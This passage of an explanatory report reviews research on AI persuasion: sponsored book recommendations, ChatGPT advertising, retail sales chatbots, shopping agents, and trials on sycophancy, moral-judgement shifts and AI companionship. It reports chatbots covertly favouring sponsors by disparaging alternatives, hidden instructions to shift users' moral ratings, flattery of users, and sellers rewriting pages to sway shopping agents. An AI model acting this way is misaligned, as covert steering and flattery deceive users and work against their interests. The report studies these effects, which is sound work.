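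A label on an ordinary advertisement shows which part of the page a seller has paid for. In the experiment, the label was attached to a book, but the chatbot could persuade through everything it wrote, including its comments on the other books. Someone could notice the label and still accept the chatbot's opinion that another novel was rather slow. The models also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality.

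Salvi and colleagues sorted the models' techniques into eleven types and counted how often each appeared in descriptions of sponsored and other books. The models used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books almost every time, and were far more likely to connect those books to what the reader had asked for. They also wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on another book. They gave the other books caveats or a flat summary that offered no reason to be interested. For example, if someone wants an atmospheric mystery, a model might spend a paragraph on how well the sponsored book fits and remark that some readers find the alternative hard to get into.

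Playing down the alternatives seemed to matter more than praising the sponsored book. Choosing a sponsored book was most strongly associated with caveats about other books, followed by flat descriptions of them. The models adapted their techniques to each reader, so these associations may partly reflect which readers were easy to persuade. The pattern still differs from that in the political experiments, where the most persuasive conversations usually contained the most checkable claims. Descriptions of sponsored books sounded more confident and less analytical than those of other books, and outright fabrication was rare.

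A fact-checker would therefore have found little to object to in most of these conversations. Readers could check the reasons the chatbot gave them, but not the ones it left out. The hidden version was clearly manipulative, but the labelled version is harder to classify because those readers knew that the chatbot would promote certain books.

### Redirecting demand

After choosing, participants could keep their book or exchange it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers had predicted that people who talked to a chatbot would be keener to keep their books. They interpret the result as a sign of real conviction, because readers pushed into choosing books they didn't want would have taken the dollar.

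The share most likely stayed the same because the chatbot changed which book people chose without changing how much they wanted a book. The catalogue came from lists of readers' favourites, so it contained many acceptable choices for almost anyone. A reader steered from one well-liked thriller to another gets a book of about the same value.

Suppose that 35% of people keep their book whichever one they pick. Out of 100 people using the search page, about 22 choose a sponsored book and 8 keep it. With the persuasive chatbot, 61 choose one and 21 keep it. People keep 35 books in total in both cases, so the sponsors' 13 extra sales all come from other publishers. Persuasion of this kind shifts demand between sellers without increasing the total. It could still be very profitable, since a seller cares about its own sales, not the size of the market.

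The test was too weak to show that redirected readers were as well off as before, because it could have missed differences of up to about 7 percentage points between two groups. The chatbot redirected about 39% of readers. Even if each of them had become 15 points less likely to keep the book, the share of the whole group who kept it would have fallen by only about 6 points.

The readers also had little at stake. About two-thirds preferred $1 to a book that typically sold for $7.40, and in a pilot almost everyone preferred $2 to a book. People who value all the options at less than a dollar have little reason to resist a recommendation. Someone choosing a laptop or a mortgage would probably compare more carefully, though sellers of expensive products would also pay more to influence the choice.

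The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly a seventh, in each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. It fell by 3.2 points among those whose chatbot had only listed sponsored books first, and hardly at all among those who had used the search page. People may therefore have reacted mostly to learning that their chatbot had sponsors, whether or not it had tried to persuade them. Those who had seen labels throughout reacted as strongly as those who had not.

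### How advertising in ChatGPT works

In October 2024, Sam Altman called advertising in AI chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort for OpenAI, according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Logged-in adults see them if they use the free version or Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. More expensive subscriptions have no ads.

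The business grew quickly. By spring its annualised run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, had passed $100 million, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that it had reached $1 billion by 31 August. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In early December the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the run rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a major online shopping day. This may be a seasonal peak, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). A rate of $3 billion a year is about $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2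 billion weekly users.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the system picks an ad:

1. It turns the context of the conversation into search queries and strings of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find ads that might fit.
2. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Filters remove ads that are irrelevant or duplicated, that break OpenAI's policies, or that don't fit the advertiser's targeting or budget.
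4. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. A last check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise it appears below ChatGPT's reply, with a neutral introduction by another model.

Someone planning a party might get an answer with recipes and, below it, an ad for a meal kit. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the system can also choose ads based on a user's past chats and past reactions to ads. During the test, OpenAI did not allow ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics, or for users it believed were under 18. Advertisers see total views and clicks but not users' conversations. According to Axios (2026), most campaigns use bidding that charges per click or aims for outcomes such as purchases.

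Before the launch, OpenAI set out its advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It said ads would be clearly labeled and separate from answers, and would not influence what ChatGPT recommends. It also promised to put users' trust ahead of revenue.

### How far this is from the persuasive chatbot

The experiment's chatbot was so effective because the model giving the advice was told which book was sponsored and instructed to favour it. OpenAI says separate models and code handle the advertising in ChatGPT. The experiment's nearest equivalent to ChatGPT's standard ads is the chatbot that put sponsored books first and described them neutrally, which exceeded chance by at most about seven points. These results give little reason to expect the standard ads to sway shoppers much more than search ads do.

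In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an ad talk to an AI agent that a business sponsors (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reported that users can explain what matters to them, ask questions and then follow a link to the company's website. Only selected American advertisers had access.

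| | Persuasive chatbot in the experiment | Standard ChatGPT ad | Sponsored Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the case for the product | The assistant that gives the advice | An ad below the answer | A separate agent for the business |
| What the shopper hears about alternatives | The same assistant plays them down | ChatGPT discusses them in an answer that ads do not influence, by OpenAI's account | ChatGPT's original conversation remains separate |
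| Disclosure | Warning and labels in one version only | Label | Label |
| Can it answer objections? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How the shopper meets it | By asking for a recommendation | The system matches an ad to the conversation | By clicking an ad |

A Sponsored Agent most resembles the labelled chatbot that got 55.5% of readers to choose a sponsored book, but it should be less influential for two reasons. Its users know they have left ChatGPT to talk to a sales agent. They can also go back and ask ChatGPT whether the product is any good, which would make it harder for the agent to succeed by playing down rival products.

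The agent in an ad also reaches only people who click. Suppose one in a hundred people who see the ad open a conversation with the agent. Even if the agent shifted their choices by 39 percentage points, as much as the persuasive chatbot did relative to search, it would change only about 0.4% of choices among everyone who saw the ad. A persuasive instruction inside ChatGPT itself would reach everyone who asked for advice on the subject.

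최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that OpenAI is also introducing a feature that adjusts the wording of standard ads to the conversation around them. In October the company added picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

Outsiders can partly check whether answers remain independent of advertising. Researchers could repeatedly ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, and count how often advertisers' products come up. This would reveal a crude preference for companies that pay, but not a preference that OpenAI had trained into every version of the model. The same limit applies to checks for political slant.

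### Pressure on the separation

The e-book results show why an advertising business might want to stop separating ads from a chatbot's answers. In the experiment, people chose sponsored books more than twice as often with the persuasive chatbot as with neutral placement. If advertisers pay for clicks and purchases, a chatbot that steers choices earns more than one that displays ads in a box.

MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that days before the $1 billion announcement, agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they weren't getting results from the ads. OpenAI answered with the example of an online shop that made three times what it spent on ads over 28 days. Such a figure usually counts everyone who buys after an ad, including those who would have bought anyway, so it doesn't show how many sales the ads caused. In November OpenAI had unused ad space, and The Information's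 *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that it was turning to outside advertising companies to fill it.

NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that ads in a labelled box are unlikely to satisfy advertisers, because ChatGPT's appeal lies in its personal conversations, and that this could lead to ads inside the answers. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned that companies often start with strict rules and loosen them as they need more revenue. According to the trade publication Communicate, she pointed to Facebook as an example.

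OpenAI needs ad revenue. EMARKETER cites internal documents that forecast a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) describes pressure to justify a valuation of $852 billion before an expected stock market listing. The Daily Upside reports that in April the company expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026. The annualized rates it has announced since then imply a total of at most about $1.3 billion, even if each rate had already applied for months before it was announced.

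The strongest commercial argument for keeping ads separate from answers is that ads remain a small part of the business. OpenAI projected about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026. If biased answers drove away a tenth of that, the company would lose more than the ads earned even at the holiday pace. The argument is weaker because the people who see ads pay little or nothing, so the company risks less by annoying them than by annoying its business customers. It could bias answers in the free service but not in the expensive one.

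Competition also discourages biased recommendations. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl commercial in February 2026 that criticised advertising in AI chatbots, and anyone who distrusts ChatGPT's recommendations can ask another chatbot. If OpenAI did bias its recommendations, its public promises would make exposure more embarrassing, because an employee or an auditor could prove that it had broken them. Disclosure laws add a legal risk. In the eight-week trial, users also became slightly less willing to recommend an assistant that covertly argued politics with them.

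OpenAI reported in March that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. This suggests that people tolerate separate, labelled ads, but it is weak evidence of how they would react to persuasion inside the answers.

A Sponsored Agent lets OpenAI get some of the benefit of conversational persuasion without breaking its promise about answers, because the business makes its sales pitch in a separate conversation. More and better sales agents alongside the answers therefore seem likelier in the next few years than secret instructions that shape the answers themselves. The effect on shoppers would then depend on how many choose to talk to the agents and how clearly they remember who is paying.

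### What happened to sales at a real retailer

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised trials at a large online retailer that sells to customers in more than 100 countries. Unlike participants in the e-book experiment, these customers spent their own money. The retailer ran the trials between September 2023 and June 2024, with models that are now several generations old.

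The trial closest to a conversation with a salesperson involved 44,614 people who contacted the retailer with pre-purchase questions about one of its own products. Two-thirds reached an AI chatbot, and the others received the retailer's usual automatic message saying that no customer service was available. Over two months, people assigned to the chatbot spent 16.3% more. About 7.3% of them bought something, compared with 6.0% of the others, and the average purchase size did not change detectably.

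A message refusing help might have put some customers off, which would exaggerate the chatbot's effect, so the researchers also compared the chatbot with human staff. The chatbot alone did about as well as the staff. Customers who started with the chatbot and could move on to a person spent 11.5% more than those who had only human staff, though the evidence for this difference is weaker (p < 0.1).

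| Use of AI | Comparison | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | No service | +16.3% |
| Chatbot with human backup | Human staff alone | +11.5% (p < 0.1) |
| Rewriting of customers' search queries | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Extra product descriptions | Existing descriptions | +2.1% |
| Phone notifications | Messages by staff | +1.6% (not significant) |
| Titles for Google ads | Sellers' titles | −4.5% (not significant) |

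The uses that look most like advertising did worst. The AI system wrote nearly 2.7 million different notification messages, while staff had written about 2,000. Among 13.7 million customers, the AI messages produced no detectable increase in sales, although slightly more people made a purchase. Only about 40% of the group assigned to AI messages received one, which diluted the effect. But the result fits the political experiments, in which tailoring messages added little.

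The sixth trial tested an AI agent that argues against customers in chargebacks, where a customer disputes a card payment and asks for the money back. The agent prepared the sellers' defences and raised their success rate by 15% over outsourced workers, according to the retailer's own analysis, which gave no measure of statistical certainty. The workers had used general templates for most cases, so much of the gain may have come from giving each case an individual reply. The seventh trial tested live translation for customer service.

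Better information and better persuasion could both explain the chatbot's extra sales. For example, a customer may buy a charger because she learns that it fits her phone. Fang and colleagues had no transcripts and could not separate the two explanations, but they did look for signs of regret. Customers who had used the chatbot did not return more of their purchases, and their ratings were if anything slightly better. Returns are an imperfect measure of regret, since customers may not bother to send back a cheap item bought from abroad. Two of the researchers had been consultants to the retailer, and a third was its employee.

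These trials appear to show AI creating demand, whereas the e-book experiment showed AI redirecting it. The trials can't establish this, because the researchers saw only what people spent at one retailer. A customer who bought a charger there after talking to the chatbot might otherwise have bought one elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that some of the 16.3% gain will disappear if every retailer installs an equally good chatbot. The rest would come from people who would otherwise have given up on buying the product. New and infrequent customers responded most, which suggests that part of the gain comes from helping people with an unfamiliar shop.

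### When customers come back

People shop repeatedly, so they have chances to learn that a chatbot's recommendations are poor. They should learn this most easily when they can soon judge a product's quality and know what else was available. Somebody who buys three dull books on a chatbot's advice may stop asking it about books. A bad recommendation for insurance or vitamins may not become apparent for years, if ever.

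The e-book results suggest that people can learn only so much from experience, even with simple products. They have no reason to be disappointed if a chatbot steers them between equally good options, and if it steers them to a slightly worse one by underselling the best, they will rarely find out because they never try the best. A company could therefore earn money from small distortions for years and keep its customers' trust, as long as it refused to promote obviously bad products. This would hurt sellers who didn't pay for promotion and, if advertisers passed on the cost of the ads, everyone who bought from those advertisers.

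A company's willingness to risk its users' trust depends on how long it expects to benefit from that trust. A profitable company with loyal users has good reason to protect it, while one that is running out of money, or losing users to a better model, may prefer advertising revenue now. A company can move from one position to the other within a few years, so its present policy is weak evidence about its policy in 2036.

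Competition among sellers would also change the effect. In the experiment, only one book in five had a sponsor, and the other publishers did not respond. A chatbot can't steer every shopper towards every advertiser at once. If all the publishers bid for the recommendation, each would keep roughly its original share of sales, and the chatbot's owner would collect most of the extra profit through the auction. Persuasion could then be strong in each conversation but have little visible effect on what people buy overall.

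Real sponsors would also differ from the random ones in the experiment because an ad system that selects relevant products and charges for results tends to favour products people are likely to want. Salvi and colleagues point out that this could make steering more effective. It could also make steering less harmful to shoppers. Shoppers would be worse off if the products with the highest profit margins won the bidding, since a high margin may just mean a high price.

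OpenAI could measure much of this by withholding ads or Sponsored Agents from randomly chosen users for a year, then comparing what the two groups bought and returned and whether they kept using ChatGPT. It already offers advertisers tools that record purchases after an ad. Published results would be far more informative about the long run than another study of a single shopping session.

### Software that does the buying

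All of this assumes that a person makes the final choice, but companies are also building purchasing agents, AI systems that search, compare and sometimes pay on someone's behalf. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting logged-in users buy from participating sellers, including Walmart and Etsy, without leaving ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, a briefing for the advertising industry, cites an estimate by the media agency PHD and the research company WARC that AI agents will facilitate $944 billion of consumer spending in 2026 and $3.35 trillion by 2030. "Facilitate" may cover many purchases in which an agent only helped someone compare products, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much buying people hand over to agents.

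A shopping agent would change whom sellers have to persuade. Suppose a family tells one to find a quiet washing machine for under $600. The agent can read forty product pages and hundreds of reviews without getting bored or feeling obliged to a friendly salesperson. Sellers would gain less from charm and more from low prices, complete specifications and good reviews. If the agent served only the family, it could protect them from much of the persuasion people face when they shop for themselves.

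Sellers would also look for ways to influence the agent. Political campaigns have already rewritten their web pages to change what chatbots say about candidates, and a washing machine company can do the same. If millions of households used the same few agents, wording that influenced one agent could win sales from all the households that used it. The agent's developer could test for such wording and train the agent to ignore it, which would start a contest like the one between search engines and people who try to manipulate their rankings.

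The greater danger to the family is an agent whose operator also takes money from sellers. Most readers in the e-book experiment failed to notice that the chatbot favoured some books, even though they saw several and made their own choice. A family that sees only the washing machine that arrives has even less information. It could check the price and whether the machine was quiet, but it wouldn't know which machines the agent had passed over or why. An agent that reorders groceries every week could repeat the same biased choice for years.

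People would still decide which agent to use, how much to spend and which choices to leave to it. Advertisers who could no longer influence the choice of washing machine would have more reason to influence those decisions.

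## Weeks of personal advice from a chatbot

A chatbot can influence personal decisions, such as whether to quit a job or forgive a sister, though usually no seller or campaign has paid for its answer. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Afterwards 75% reported following its advice, and their well-being did not improve.

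People bring personal questions to chatbots themselves, whereas the covert assistant in the eight-week trial had to wait for an opportunity. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Practical guidance, a much broader category, made up 28.8%.

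*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which people did four career exercises, such as choosing a goal and planning three steps towards it. Some did the exercises with GPT-4o and others in a written journal. Those who talked to the AI ended up less committed to their career plans. That might be good for someone with a bad plan, but it is probably not what most participants wanted.

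### Three weeks with a flattering adviser

Sycophancy, or flattery of the user, is the form of unintended influence that researchers have studied most closely. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, recruited 1,400 American adults and randomly divided them into four groups. One group used no AI. The others discussed personal problems with a version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks:

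- The sycophantic assistant supported whatever the user thought.
- The challenging assistant questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments.
- The neutral assistant presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

GPT-4o tends to flatter people without being told to, so the researchers ran the neutral replies through the model a second time to remove validating language. They also chose topics where flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

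| Outcome (1,364 people analysed) | Sycophantic compared with neutral assistant |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with human company, from 1 to 7 | 5.51 against 5.70 (0.20 SD lower) |
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers | Smaller by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference (−0.03 SD) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference (−0.08 SD) |
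| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference (0.01 SD) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No detectable difference (0.06 SD) |

The people with the sycophantic assistant saw their friends and families as much as before but enjoyed it slightly less. The researchers think this is because they compared the people in their lives with the AI. Users of the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points better understood by those people than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic one. In a statistical analysis, this smaller gap accounted for 41% of the loss of satisfaction. Sycophantic chats about a quarrel may also have left people thinking worse of the other person, but in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation didn't make them blame the other person more.

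Intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong, did not change, and this result is harder to interpret. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one conversation with a sycophantic AI left people with more extreme political views, or less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. The results are compatible if flattery changes what people think about the issue they are discussing but not their general attitude to their own opinions. A trial that measured only the general attitude would then not detect the effect.

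Both effects the trial found are small. They are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though not by a wide margin, and the researchers had registered the satisfaction question as exploratory. The comparison also isolates flattery, so it can't show how an ordinary chatbot, which flatters somewhat less, would affect someone who would otherwise have used none. The effects weren't concentrated among people with few social ties, so if they are real, they probably apply to fairly ordinary users.

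### Why the flattery persists

Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three assistants without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This preference helps explain why training on users' approval tends to produce sycophantic models.

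Stanford researchers found that they could modify models to be less sycophantic, and that even making a model begin its output with "wait a minute" made it more critical (Stanford University, 2026). Warning users seems to help less. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a real dispute with a sycophantic model, and some of them saw a banner warning of its flattery. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

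### Moral judgements after a five-minute chat

Flattery pushes people further in the direction they were already leaning. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could push them the other way. In Hong Kong, 53 people with an average age of 23 rated how immoral eight actions were from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the actions, it chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. For the other four, it had hidden instructions to argue for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. It mostly asked questions and raised considerations, without telling people to change their rating.

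| Direction of the chatbot's argument | Before | Just after | 14 to 16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot moved judgements in both directions, by half a point towards leniency and by 1.25 points towards strictness. Over the two weeks after the chat, the averages moved slightly further and the standardised effect sizes rose, but the change was far from statistically significant in either direction. Teng and colleagues nevertheless report that the effect grew stronger over this period.

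The follow-up figures also have a problem. Someone who gives an unusually high rating one day will tend to give a lower one the next time, because ratings are partly chance. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, so this drift would look like persuasion. To check for it, Teng and colleagues split the ratings from the unrelated chats into high and low ones. These ratings hardly moved within the session, so drift explains little of the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, though, the high ratings fell significantly without any persuasion, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same.

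The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. It also means that the chatbot's effect on those judgements shrank, because some of the people it had not persuaded drifted the same way on their own. The effect was still present after two weeks, but the evidence suggests it had faded somewhat. The sample was too small to support a conclusion about the stricter judgements.

An unrelated chat is also a weak comparison, because five minutes of thinking about the manager and the relative might make anyone's judgement more moderate, whichever side the chatbot takes. A neutral discussion of the same action would have separated the effect of reflection from that of persuasion. Ratings of a few short scenarios are also limited evidence about people's "moral values". Their views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed much less consistently, which suggests that the chatbot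 had not changed their moral views very deeply.

### Five days of tailored advice

An adviser who knows a person well might have more influence over them. In the five-day study *Tailored to you*, participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about the user's life and personality. Another group's chatbot received summaries of the previous days' conversations. The third group's chatbot had neither and started afresh every day.

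Tailoring at first made people less willing to take the chatbot's advice. After the first session, willingness was 0.41 SD lower with the profile and 0.35 SD lower with the memory than with the untailored chatbot. The researchers suggest that people find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them before they have got to know it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the memory was still empty on the first day. The chatbot with the memory had only the same tailoring instructions as the one with the profile, so the way these made it phrase its replies may have put people off.

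Willingness to take advice then rose in all three groups, by about 0.08 SD a session with the untailored chatbot. It rose about 0.05 SD a session faster with the profile. Over the four remaining sessions, that would have cut the profile group's deficit roughly in half:

−0.41 + 4 × 0.05 = −0.21 SD.

People also felt closer to the chatbot and thought it more competent with each day, whether or not it had any information about them. Personalisation added little, as in the political experiments, even though the profiles of each person were much fuller.

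By the end, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Comfort with asking people had fallen in the groups whose chatbot was untailored or had a memory. It held up better in the profile group, perhaps because a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend. Because every group talked to an AI, the study can't establish how much of the overall change came from the AI and how much from answering questions about relationships for five days.

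After the last session, people did a task that measured behaviour more directly, in which the AI suggested alternative uses for a household item. The groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions, but people whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones. This exploratory finding is consistent with the idea that familiarity lowers people's guard against reasonable advice without making them accept nonsense.

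### A year with AI companions

Only one of these studies followed people for as long as a year, and the researchers did not control what participants did. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, friends and romantic partners. About twelve months later, 439 of them answered again.

Use was fairly stable. People who had used the chatbots one standard deviation (SD) more intensively than average in the first survey were 0.43 SD above average in the second. Heavier users in the first survey also tended to confide in the chatbots and use them for companionship more in the second, even after adjusting for how much they had done so initially. Among the 331 people who were still using the chatbots, the number whose descriptions of the relationship involved companionship rose from 173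 to 217.

People who used chatbots more heavily and kept doing so tended to have slightly lower well-being. Each additional standard deviation of use intensity in the first survey predicted well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. This was an indirect association through continued use, and the researchers detected no direct one. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link in the researchers' analysis.

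An observational study like this one can show that intensive users tend to remain intensive users. Because it measured well-being twice, it can also provide some evidence that the unhappiness wasn't all there beforehand, but it can't establish that the chatbots caused it. Suppose a woman moves to a new city between the two surveys, loses touch with her friends, feels worse and starts talking to a companion every night. The data would look the same as if the companion had drawn her away from her friends. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether that time fell before or after chatbot use rose.

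Another problem is that 63% of participants didn't answer the second survey. On average, they had been heavier users and happier than those who did. Most were no longer active on the website where they were recruited. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but the correction relies on characteristics they had measured, and nobody can check how the missing people were doing.

### Does influence build up, level off or fade?

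The clearest evidence on repeated conversations comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to measure their effects. The researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They directly adjusted the model's internal activity so that its manner ranged from cold and formal to very friendly and relationship-seeking. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

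In the first session, people found the friendly models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Each week, people also reported more sadness at the end of their conversations, especially with the friendly models. After the month, those who had used friendly models scored 5.8 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future than those who had used cold ones. The researchers describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from addictions. About 23% of participants individually showed this pattern. However, much of the sadness appeared in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the model, so part of the increase may reflect the end of the trial.

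A single conversation with a friendly model had no detectable effect a month later on whether people wanted AI companionship. This doesn't show that the effect requires repeated conversations, because people in the four-week trial had talked to their model within the last few days, while the others had not done so for a month. Even one conversation might have an effect that wears off within a month, and the effect in the four-week trial might have come from recent conversations and not yet worn off.

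Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied people who had short daily conversations with ChatGPT for 28 days. The share who would choose AI to talk about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could pick both). Preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and by 9.5 among those who could talk about anything. It did not rise among those assigned impersonal topics, so using a chatbot every day apparently isn't enough to lead people to confide in it.

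| Study | Contact | Grew | Levelled off or stayed flat | Faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tailored to you* | 5 sessions in 5 days | Willingness to take advice; closeness; perceived competence | How appropriate the replies seemed | |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 sessions in 3 weeks | Feeling understood by the AI | Shift towards AI as an adviser, after an early start | Some session ratings, slightly |
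| Kirk and colleagues | 20 sessions in 4 weeks | Sadness at parting | Seeing the AI as a friend, after the first week | Enjoyment of friendly models; feeling understood by the AI |
| Teng and colleagues | One chat per scenario, then 2 weeks | | Shift in ratings, at face value | Shift towards leniency, relative to unpersuaded ratings |

Over several weeks, people seem to become more attached to a chatbot but enjoy talking to it less, and they seem to settle quickly on what it is good for. Participants' sense of being understood rose in one trial and fell in the other. Possible reasons include that the trials used different models and that half of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked about government policy instead of their own lives.

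Willingness to follow a chatbot's advice may rise briefly and then level off. It rose every day in *Tailored to you*, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no increase over three weeks when they asked a similar question after each of 12 sessions. New users may need a few conversations to decide how far to trust a chatbot, and then have little reason to change their minds. This is only a guess, since the two studies used different models and questions.

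Nearly all of this evidence concerns how people feel about the chatbot or about other people. Teng and colleagues measured a changed opinion, but only after one conversation on each scenario. No study here tests whether a chatbot that has advised someone for months can change that person's mind about a particular question more easily than a new chatbot could. These trials support the first part of Barnes's 2021 story, in which a chatbot becomes a stronger rival to friends as a source of advice, but they don't test the later part, in which it uses that position to change minds.

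### Why three weeks says little about three years

Willingness to take advice cannot keep rising at the early rate. An increase of 0.08 SD with every daily session would add up to nearly 88 SD over three years, which is absurd. Short trials are a poor way to find out where the rise levels off.

Suppose the effect of a flattering chatbot after t weeks follows the curve

effect = L × (1 − e^(−t/k)),

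where L is the level it eventually reaches and k is the number of weeks it takes to get about 63% of the way there. Suppose also that it is 0.2 SD after three weeks, close to what Ibrahim and colleagues found. If k is one week, the effect is nearly complete and will never exceed 0.21 SD. If k is ten weeks, it will reach 0.77 SD, a large change in how people feel about their friends. After the first week, the two curves differ by only 0.06 SD. With about 340 people in each group, the typical chance error in a comparison is around 0.08 SD, so that week's data could not tell them apart. The early appearance of the shift towards AI advice favours the fast curve, but not strongly.

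The curve also holds only if nothing else changes. Someone who leaves a job because a chatbot praised the idea may need a year to find out whether it was a mistake, and might then trust the chatbot less. Friends may notice that a person no longer asks their opinion and stop offering it. Or they may object, which would make them even less pleasant to talk to than the chatbot. Three weeks is too short for most of these reactions to happen.

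The products also change. Ibrahim and colleagues used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and wiped its memory after every conversation, but an assistant in 2029 may remember years of its user's troubles and speak aloud. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of ways to study people's use of AI over time, notes that controlled trials typically last weeks, which limits how realistic they are. Participants talk on a schedule, often about subjects someone else chose, and know when the trial will end.

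### Who becomes a heavy user

Researchers could avoid the short time span by studying people who have already used chatbots for years, but those people are not a random sample. Suppose 1,000 people try an AI companion, and 200 of them are lonely. Half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others keep using it for a year. That leaves 100 lonely users and 80 others, so 56% of the remaining users are lonely, compared with 12% of those who stopped. Researchers who surveyed both groups would find a strong link between companion use and loneliness even if the companion had not affected anyone's loneliness.

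Selection can also hide harm. If people whom a chatbot makes miserable tend to stop using it, a study of long-term users will include mostly those who could tolerate it. Zhang and colleagues' study accepted only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month, so it missed anyone who quit after a bad first week. Of the 439 who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. The researchers kept them in the main analysis, which helps, but they couldn't include people who quit and never answered.

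Randomised trials solve this problem by deciding who uses a chatbot, but some of the people assigned one wouldn't have chosen it. Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI's support clearly above the human's only if they had said they preferred the AI, although its replies were equally empathetic to both groups. A trial that assigns everyone a chatbot may therefore underestimate how much it benefits people who would choose to use one. But talking to the AI made people more likely to choose it next time, whatever they had initially preferred.

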